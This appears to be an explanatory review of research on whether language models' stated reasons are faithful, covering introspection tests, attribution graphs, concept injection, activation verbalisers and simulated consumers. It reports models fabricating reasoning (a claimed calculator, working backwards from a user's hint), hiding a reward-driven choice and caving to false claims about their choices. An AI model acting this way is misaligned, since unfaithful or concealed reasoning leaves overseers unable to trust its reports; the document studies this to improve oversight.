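Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then read off its second character. This would give the model real access to information about itself, but only about what it will do, not why. It would also explain why the models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write.

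One of the negative results bears more directly on stated reasons. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence a model's answers. Llama predicted its own susceptibility with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Llama's access to itself gave it no advantage in recognising a kind of influence that reasoning traces often leave out.

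Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no advantage at all in 21 open models that had received no training in self-prediction. They measured which of two sentences a model prefers directly, from the probabilities it assigns to them:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If it can observe its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than a near twin's. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result.

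Song and colleagues argue that Binder and colleagues did not control for this similarity. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so GPT-4o may have predicted Llama poorly because of those differences rather than because it lacked introspective access to Llama. But finding no advantage in models that weren't trained for self-prediction does not show that training can't create one. Training a model very similar to Llama to predict Llama would help separate the two explanations.

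### A stricter definition of introspection

The disagreement is partly about what introspection means. One proposal counts any accurate report that is causally connected to the internal state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would include a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer. They count a report as introspection only if the process that produces it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

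An experiment with the temperature setting illustrates the difference. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same sentence. Similarly, if a simulated shopkeeper rereads the log to infer why it refused a customer, anyone with the log could make the same inference.

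The planted preferences may also fail this stricter test. Singh and colleagues note that an outsider allowed to sample the model's choices can also estimate the weights. Atkinson and colleagues did this with only 16 choices per character, using the probabilities the model gave to each option, whereas they averaged 24 prompts to get the model's own report. In their best model, the weights estimated from choices correlated at 0.92 with the planted ones. For preferences like these, the outsider's method seems to take less compute and be more accurate.

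An agent's report about itself can still be useful without privileged access. A designer who wants to know how an agent weighs price against quality needs a correct answer, and may not care how the agent found it. Privileged access matters more when outsiders have no practical way to check the answer, for instance because the situation is too rare to sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the main practical advantage of self-explanation is convenience, since anyone can ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat.

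### Training models to explain themselves

Several groups have tried to make self-explanations more accurate by training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability tools to produce correct explanations, such as which words in a prompt had influenced an output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training another model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations, which another model first has to learn to interpret.

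The correct explanations go out of date if the model's behaviour changes during training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed explanations of how earlier versions of themselves, or similar models, had behaved. The trained models often described their own current behaviour better than the behaviour in the training examples, as long as the old explanations stayed sufficiently correlated with what the model was now doing. Such models seem to learn more than a list of facts about themselves, so outdated stored knowledge is less of a concern.

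Other methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) reward a model for disclosing the factors that affected its decision, and report that models can learn both to identify and to disclose these factors. They also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. *Self-CTRL* (2026) aims to make a model's general description of its behaviour match what it does in particular cases. If the description includes refusing requests that encourage discrimination, the model should refuse such a request when it receives one. The model produces the description and the response separately, without seeing one when it writes the other.

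In a position paper, *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make such agreement a general goal of training. Ordinary training scores each response by itself, which can't reveal a contradiction between two responses. They propose adding a term that scores related responses together:

training objective = L + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

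L is the ordinary objective, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets. The function φ gives a higher score when the responses y₁ and y₂ to the prompts x₁ and x₂ are consistent, and E is the average over sampled responses. If the method is applied to stated reasons, y₁ might be "I refused because stock was low" and y₂ might be the agent's decision when there is plenty of stock. φ would then be higher for a sale than for another refusal, because only the sale is consistent with the stated reason.

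Pres and colleagues argue that a language model could do much of the scoring, because recognising an inconsistency is often easier than writing the right answer. They acknowledge that a model might become consistent in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they want to keep the ordinary objective as well. Another risk is that people who judge consistency will reward explanations for sounding plausible.

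### When behaviour changes to match the explanation

When a model's stated reason contradicts its choice, training can change the explanation to fit the behaviour, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or change the behaviour to fit the explanation, which they call self-alignment.

For the model that chooses dark flats but reports weights of 60, 80 and 40, self-description would change the report to 90, −70 and 40, while self-alignment would keep the report and make the model choose bright flats. Either way, the correlation between reported and recovered weights would rise to 1. Training for counterfactual simulatability could likewise change either the model's explanations or its behaviour. A researcher can check whether the behaviour has changed by comparing the weights recovered from the model's choices before and after training.

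Changing the behaviour to match the explanation is acceptable if the explanation states a rule that the agent ought to follow. If the shopkeeper cites the rule about regular customers from its role description but refuses everyone, training it to sell when stock is high would correct a fault. Similarly, a company might want a loan-screening agent to use only the criteria it states, provided those criteria are legitimate. In both cases, people have approved the stated reason independently of the model, and they want to know what the agent will do from now on.

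Training an agent until its behaviour agrees with its stated reasons isn't acceptable if the purpose is to find out why it has been acting as it has. An investigator who trains an agent to match its account of an earlier attack learns nothing about that attack and alters the evidence. The same problem arises for a researcher studying how a model behaves without such training.

Training simulated people to act on their stated reasons can also make a simulation less realistic, because the reasons people give are often simpler than the real causes of their choices. For example, a real consumer may claim to care only about price but keep buying a familiar brand. Training a simulated consumer to buy the cheapest product would make its stated reason true, but it would no longer reproduce this behavior.

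## Mental arithmetic traced inside the model

Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had planted the preferences themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the causes of answers inside a model without planting anything. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, and it wrote 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

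Every step of this explanation is correct and the steps lead to 95, so it would pass any check of facts or logic, but the model had computed the answer in a different way.

### From features to a graph

In each layer of a language model, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and artificial neurons then process the information at each position. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The Anthropic team therefore trained a replacement network to imitate the neurons' output using features, which often correspond to one recognisable concept. About 235 of the 30 million features for Haiku are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active, so one that responds to passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".

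An attribution graph shows which features led to one token of the model's output. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight:

A = a × w

Here a is the activity of s, and w is the strength of its connection to t. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

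Because the graph describes the replacement network, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activity of some features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph traced a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

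### Two paths to 95

To find out what the features do during addition, the team ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature that responds to the size of the total forms a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits forms a grid.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other handles the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5", much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15. The two paths meet in the final layers, where each adds to the scores of the answers it supports. With invented scores, this works as follows:

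| Candidate answer | From "near 92" | From "ends in 5" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 92 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 95 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The rough path only has to narrow the sum to about ten neighbouring numbers, because only one of them ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed features in each path. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, whereas the same pattern would have given 92, so this explanation is not exact. Suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit path.

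The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Haiku's explanation was partly right, since the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But the traced paths contain no carried 1, and the tens digit comes from the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arises from training, because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add by a different process.

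A behavioural test would probably have missed this. If a researcher changed 59 to 58, carrying the one and the model's own method would both give 94, so a reader who believed the explanation would predict the new answer correctly. Such an error also wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know which facts mattered, because an agent could name those correctly while misdescribing how it combined them.

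### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which Haiku wrote out its reasoning before the answer.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | a calculation using the square root of 64 | the model computes the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | a value that it said came from a calculator | no sign of a calculation |
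| The cosine of 23,423, multiplied by 5, where the user suggests the answer 4 | a cosine of 0.8 | the model divides 4 by 5 |

Only the reasoning about the square root was faithful. Haiku had no calculator, so its explanation in the second row was false as well as unfaithful. In the third row, it worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation.

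Interventions supported this account of the third case. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion, but suggesting a wrong answer to the square root problem did not change the result.

Changing the suggested answer, as in an ordinary hint experiment, shows that the suggestion determined the model's answer, and the graph shows how. The evidence that the model guessed is weaker because it depends on not finding a calculation. As the researchers acknowledge, the model might have calculated something that their method misses, or used statistical knowledge about which cosines are common. They also had a clear idea of what they would find before they looked, which an auditor of an unfamiliar decision would not have.

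### Asking a model about an injected concept

Tracing a graph takes considerable time and expertise. If a model could accurately report its own internal activity, researchers could ask it instead. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by inserting a known concept into the internal activity of several Claude models and asking whether they detected it.

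Lindsey obtained the pattern for "dust", for example, by recording a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

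Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 concepts, at the best layer and strength. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations:

- The injection might make the model say yes to anything. But it did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no.
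- The model might claim to notice a thought because this gives it an excuse to mention the concept. When the prompt let it talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.
- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random patterns needed to be much stronger before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

These results make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and the model denies every injection it fails to identify. It would correctly report 20 injections and say "no" 180 times, and 80 of those denials (44%) would be wrong. In one actual trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm.

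A correct detection does not verify the rest of the answer either. The model described one injected thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may be an embellishment. When it detected random patterns, it named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible logic, so it may have correctly detected a pattern and made up the description.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent why it acted. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. If he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the word appeared, it replied that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text. The experiment shows that a model can describe an action as its own even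 when a researcher planted both the action and the apparent intention.

Later work has found similar abilities in open models, with large differences between them. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied in writing that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, but its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. In a Llama model, the same kind of information lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

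*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained role as an assistant, so it may be weaker when a model plays a general or a shopkeeper.

### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers can also train a separate model to describe what is happening inside another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the model's activity at a single token and layer, as a list of numbers h, and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction,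 ĥ, is close to the original:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained", h̄ is the average activity, and E is the average over many texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average activity scores 0. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own. An agent in a simulation might likewise ignore a report from its environment and leave this out of its stated reason.

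The verbaliser is a language model, and it hallucinates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check its claims about the text the original model was reading. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual claims.

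All these checks compare the descriptions with the text, which anyone can read. A claim that the model "plans to deceive the user" can't be checked this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes and test important findings by other methods.

A good reconstruction score cannot replace these tests. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in which the verbaliser first learned from deliberately false descriptions. After full training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, yet its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained version. In the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the training stage that rewards reconstruction. Both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor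 much of the information it needed.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the criterion itself. A description can identify a state without correctly explaining what the state does, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. They prefer intervention, as in the Dallas example, because its result doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

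In one intervention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the verbaliser's description so that even numbers were "penalised", converted the original and edited descriptions back into lists of numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the internal state affected the choice, but point out that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

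*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that makes hallucinations easier to catch. The method first reconstructs the source text from the model's activity, and a separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. A researcher can compare the reconstruction with the original text to see where an error arose. This helps establish what information the model had at that point, but not whether the model used it in its decision.

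### From one token to an agent's decision

An attribution graph explains a single token, while an agent's decision may depend on thousands of tokens of memory, messages and reasoning. A researcher would first have to find the point at which the model settled on its action. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, that point often came hundreds of tokens before the stated choice. Even for much simpler prompts, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight in only about a quarter of the cases they tried, and they say their successful examples capture a small fraction of what the model was doing.

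Attribution graphs can fail to explain choices from a list, which are common in simulations. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years labelled A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. The model did that through attention, which the method does not explain. A graph of an agent choosing "refuse" from a menu could be just as uninformative. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they would not show that a shopkeeper agent sold the flour because nothing had made it suspicious.

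Even after the program has simplified a graph, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers have to interpret it by choosing how to label and group the nodes. A convincing label can be wrong, just like an agent's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of their interventions.

Tracing also requires access to the model's parameters, so Anthropic can trace Claude, but an outside researcher such as Payne cannot trace the commercial models in his wargame.

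Outside researchers have therefore begun with open models and simple decisions. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that must discover which of two hidden rules assigns shapes to buckets. They found internal features that matched concepts, such as the chosen shape, in most decisions involving those concepts. But this agent learned only the game and writes no reasons to check. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar features to language model agents during training. It also uses written summaries of the agents' behaviour, because these show changes of strategy that are hard to detect from internal activity alone.

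The study closest to social simulation is *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026). In one game, 40 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of n tokens, with n between 10 and 180. The gamble is worth n/2 tokens on average, so it beats the certain payment only when n is above 100. In another game, the agents accepted or rejected an offered share of 100 tokens, and if they rejected it, both sides got nothing.

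Fan and colleagues found features related to attitudes towards risk and strengthened those features to change the agents' choices. They also trained probes on examples of risk-taking, which gave finer control. Both methods often changed behaviour more effectively than a simple instruction to take risks, but the advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning.

Strengthening a feature shows that it can change a choice, but not that it caused the choice an agent made on its own. To test a stated reason, a researcher would have to suppress the feature that was active when the agent chose. Suppose an agent turns down the gamble at n = 120, where it is worth 60 tokens on average, and writes that it dislikes risk. If the agent usually gambles when the researcher suppresses the risk feature, but not when they suppress unrelated features, its stated reason has good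 support. If it still refuses, the agent may have confabulated the reason, the researcher may have mislabeled the feature, or the model may also represent risk in features the researcher has not found.

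## Simulated consumers compared with people's own reasons

Even if researchers could show that an agent turned down a gamble because of risk aversion, real people might turn down the same gamble for another reason. This matters to a company that simulates consumers, because it would respond differently if people found a product too expensive than if they distrusted it.

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) compared simulated reasons with real ones in a test of three proposed sunscreens. The products were SunVeda, an Ayurvedic sunscreen at 499 rupees, Dr. Anita, developed by a dermatologist, at 699, and Hae, a Korean brand, at 1,299. Ninety-four women in India rated how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 ("definitely would not buy") to 5, and then wrote why. This gave 282 ratings with reasons.

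### From written reasons to a prediction

A language model sorted the women's explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients and safety. It did not see the ratings. A reason scored +1 if the woman gave it in favor of buying the product, −1 if she gave it against buying, and 0 if she did not mention it.

Pandey and Jajoo assume that a person's background and the product shape her reasons, and that her reasons then help to predict her choice:

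p(Y, Z | D, K, X) = p(Z | D, K, X) · p(Y | D, K, X, Z)

D stands for facts about the woman, such as her age, city and personality, K for her habits and views about sunscreen, and X for the product. Z is her set of reasons and Y is her rating. The first factor on the right is the probability that she has these reasons, and the second is the probability of her rating given these reasons.

They fitted a regression for the second factor and tested it on women whose answers they had not used to fit it. Including the reasons reduced its average error in predicting the ratings from 0.863 points to 0.625.

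The regression adds or subtracts an amount for each reason, so a wrong reason can do more harm than a missing one. In an invented example, a woman considering SunVeda gives an actual rating of 2. The regression starts from 3.2 and has weights of 0.7 for trust in the evidence, 0.6 for natural ingredients and 0.3 for suitability to Indian skin and climate.

| Reasons entered | Predicted rating | Error |
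|---|---|---|
| doubts the evidence, dislikes the natural ingredients | 3.2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 1.9 | 0.1 |
| none | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| likes the natural ingredients and the local suitability | 3.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 4.1 | 2.1 |

The reasons in the top and bottom rows come from an example in the study. One respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough. Pandey and Jajoo explain that a simulated buyer may instead give the natural ingredients and local suitability as reasons to buy, because the product description presents them as advantages.

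### Simulated reasons against no reasons

To test the simulated reasons, Pandey and Jajoo entered them into the regression in place of the women's own. They also ran one control with every reason set to zero and another with the women's reasons shuffled among the 282 ratings, which kept each reason as common as before but attached it to the wrong rating.

| Reasons entered | Average error, all 282 ratings | Average error, 30 difficult cases |
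|---|---|---|
| the women's own | 0.625 | 1.278 |
| none | 0.918 | 1.760 |
| the women's own, shuffled | 1.001 | 1.853 |
| taken from simulated survey answers | 1.140 | not tested |
| taken from simulated sceptics, enthusiasts and moderates | 1.013 | not tested |
| predicted directly by a model | not tested | 2.276 |

None of the three kinds of simulated reason did better than no reasons. Reasons from the sceptics, enthusiasts and moderates did about as badly as shuffled reasons, although the model playing these roles had been given each woman's comments on the other two products.

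The simulated survey answers came from Gemma, an open model with 31 billion parameters. Less than a quarter of the model's reasons matched one that the real woman had given. The model's answers included 56% of the women's reasons for buying but only 23% of their reasons against, which is consistent with the model echoing the advertisement.

The reasons were hard to predict from the information the model had. Even classifiers trained on the women's answers had only modest success in predicting them from background and product. However, a simulator could have left the uncertain reasons at zero and done no worse than the control without reasons.

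The sample is small and covers one product category. The result for directly predicted reasons is especially uncertain, since it comes from 30 cases chosen because they were difficult.

The women's own reasons also deserve some suspicion. When Pandey and Jajoo replaced the seven kinds of reason with a count of the positive and negative points in each explanation, the average error was 0.593, slightly lower than with the detailed reasons. Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowing whether a woman liked the product rather than why.

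The women also wrote their explanations after giving their ratings. Someone who has just given a product a 2 will probably write something critical, whatever caused the low rating. Pandey and Jajoo do not claim that the reasons caused the ratings. To test whether they did, a researcher could show a random half of the respondents a lower price and see whether it raises ratings most among women who had complained about the price of similar products.

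### Judging the situation, the reasoning and the action together

Representational adequacy, the standard that Kim and Boggust proposed in September 2026, also compares an agent's reasoning with people's. They want researchers to keep and judge the scenario, the agent's reasoning and its action together. In their main example, a teenager thinks about posting that it has been a bad day, but deletes the draft because two friends are likely to take screenshots and pass them on.

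A test of behaviour alone would pass an agent that deleted the draft out of boredom, even if the person deleted it for a different reason. A test of reasoning alone would also be inadequate, because the same motive can lead to opposite actions. Kim and Boggust cite research in which privacy worries led some teenagers to withdraw and others to overshare.

Totals can also hide a change in motives. The number of posts on a platform may stay the same for years while the people posting and their reasons change. A simulation can get the number of silent teenagers right but attribute fear of judgement to the wrong ones.

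Whether a simulation is adequate always depends on the particular claim being studied. The same simulation might be good enough for studying whether an untrustworthy audience stops teenagers from confiding in others, but useless for studying addiction to the platform.

An agent's stated reasons can resemble people's reasons without being faithful, that is, without giving the actual cause of its choice. Suppose an agent simulating a teenager deletes every draft because its profile says "rarely posts", but writes that its friends might take screenshots. That reason resembles a real teenager's but is not faithful, because the agent would still delete the drafts if those friends left the platform. The reason "my profile says that I rarely post" would be faithful, but no teenager would think that way.

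The sunscreen study measures something close to adequacy by comparing simulated reasons with those of real buyers. It does not test whether the simulated reasons influenced the simulated buyers' answers. Kim and Boggust have no measurements yet and call the choice of method an open problem. They suggest asking members of the population whether they recognise the reasoning, comparing it with existing research, and checking how common each kind of reasoning is. They recommend using these sources together because people's accounts of their own motives are not fully reliable.

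### How well people know their own reasons

The classic evidence against people's self-knowledge comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, which Wu (2026) summarises in *Aligning to Illusions*, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described nonexistent differences between the stockings. Their behaviour closely resembles that of a language model that chooses the option listed first and then praises its content.

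Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, write that the original article was perhaps the most cited work in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme had continued it. They developed a new kind of experiment to fill this gap.

In that experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) repeatedly asked people which of two faces was more attractive and why. In some rounds, they secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected before asking for their reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs of women, and that the experimenter used a card trick to make the swap in three of them. Participants did not report 87% of the swaps when they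 happened, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment had ended.

Some participants justified the choice with features that only the face in their hand had, which could not have been their reason for choosing the other face. Others mentioned features of the face they had chosen, so their reasons may have been genuine. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's answer has been switched, is weaker for beliefs that people care about. According to Wu, when experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, the participants immediately noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

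A later criticism is that participants may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, point out that people regularly notice when they don't get what they chose, such as when they order food. They measured participants' pupil size for signs of unreported detection. Wu reads this work as evidence that some participants who seemed blind to the swap had registered it. Those participants' explanations would still not describe their real choice, but would come from playing along rather than from a failure of self-knowledge.

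Wu found a similar effect when 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers. Four times each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. But about 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire at the end.

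These experiments show that people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, but not that people's reasons are usually wrong. The experimenters designed the situations to separate the reason from the choice, whereas nobody swapped the sunscreens.

Whether people's stated reasons are a suitable standard for judging a simulation depends on its purpose. If a company wants to know which objections its sales staff will hear, the simulation should reproduce those reasons, even if they are rationalisations. If it wants to know what would make people buy, it needs evidence of how they respond to a change in the price or the product. An agent that reproduced the answers in the stockings experiment would talk about the quality of the fabric. A shop that acted on those answers would improve the fabric, although the position of the stockings had influenced people's choices.

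### Choice blindness in language models

Wu also tried the swap on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted at most 1.5% of these false attributions, and the other six accepted between 4.1% and 33%. In one case from a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B for its focus on practical steps. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for answering the question directly and criticised B as confusing.

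The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier choice and explanation were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first state only a choice, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false attributions, with DeepSeek-R1 accepting 51.7% of them, up from 1.5%. Six models still detected nearly all the false attributions, and one model did better without the explanation.

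Wu concludes that some models compare the claim with their own earlier text, while others go back to the answers they had judged. Neither method requires a memory of having chosen. Accepting the claim doesn't prove blindness either, because a model may be going along with the user. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other response was much better, thirteen models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

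An agent interviewed after a simulation may defend something it never did if its memory holds only a summary of its actions and either the summary or the question is wrong. Researchers can test for this by misdescribing a few actions to the agent and counting how often it objects.

### When accurate totals may be enough

Some users of simulations do not need to know anyone's reasons. A health agency, for example, may need only an accurate estimate of how many people will respond to a letter. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations are already useful for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a wrong result does little harm. Kim and Boggust agree that matching behaviour is enough if the only aim is prediction.

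The best evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Hewitt and others, which covered 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted how much each treatment would change people's answers. After adjusting for measurement error, its predictions had a 91% correlation with the actual effects, compared with 84% for predictions by members of the public. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the experiments they forecast, which were only some of the 70.

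In that study, the prompt asked GPT-4 to predict how people would respond, not to play one of them, so there were no simulated individuals whose reasons could be true or false. Anthis and colleagues recommend trying this kind of prompt more often, partly because a model playing a role may be too agreeable. The sunscreen results also favour direct forecasts. The average error in predicted ratings was 0.867 when Pandey and Jajoo took the forecast directly from the answers of the simulated sceptics, enthusiasts and moderates, and 1.013 when they passed the simulated reasons through the regression.

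Another study that Anthis and colleagues cite did simulate individuals. It gave a model interviews with 1,052 Americans, and its simulations of them predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

Yet Anthis and colleagues also list "alienness" among the unsolved problems, meaning results that look right but come from a process unlike a human one. In personality tests, for example, language models reproduced the broad patterns but not the answers to individual questions. Anthis and colleagues think alienness matters more in cognitive psychology than in fields such as macroeconomics, which need less detail about individuals.

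Simulated answers may also be inaccurate in aggregate. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models against 30 findings from research on people. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better.

Those scores are hard to interpret for the eleven tests of behaviour. If a change of circumstances has no effect on the agents, the score is 50. If the change raises the share of agents who disclose something from 50% to 70%, the score is only about 54. A score of 95 requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. The formula gives larger effects higher scores, even when the effects are larger than in people, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean an accurate total.

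### The same total from different causes

Reproducing a total exactly does not show what caused it, because different mechanisms can lead to the same result. Researchers call this equifinality. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers refuse a sunscreen, and two simulations both reproduce this number. Each simulated shopper who refuses has one objection, either to the price or to the evidence that the product works.

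| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse because of the price | 40 | 10 |
| Refuse because they doubt the evidence | 20 | 50 |
| Total refusals now | 60 | 60 |
| Refusals after a large price cut | 20 | 50 |
| Refusals after a convincing clinical trial | 40 | 10 |

A company cannot tell from present sales which simulation is right, but if it relied on the wrong one, it would spend money on the wrong remedy. Kim and Boggust give a similar example from public health. One pregnant woman misses an automated health call because she shares a phone with her household, and another because she distrusts the caller. Only the second might respond to a campaign to build trust.

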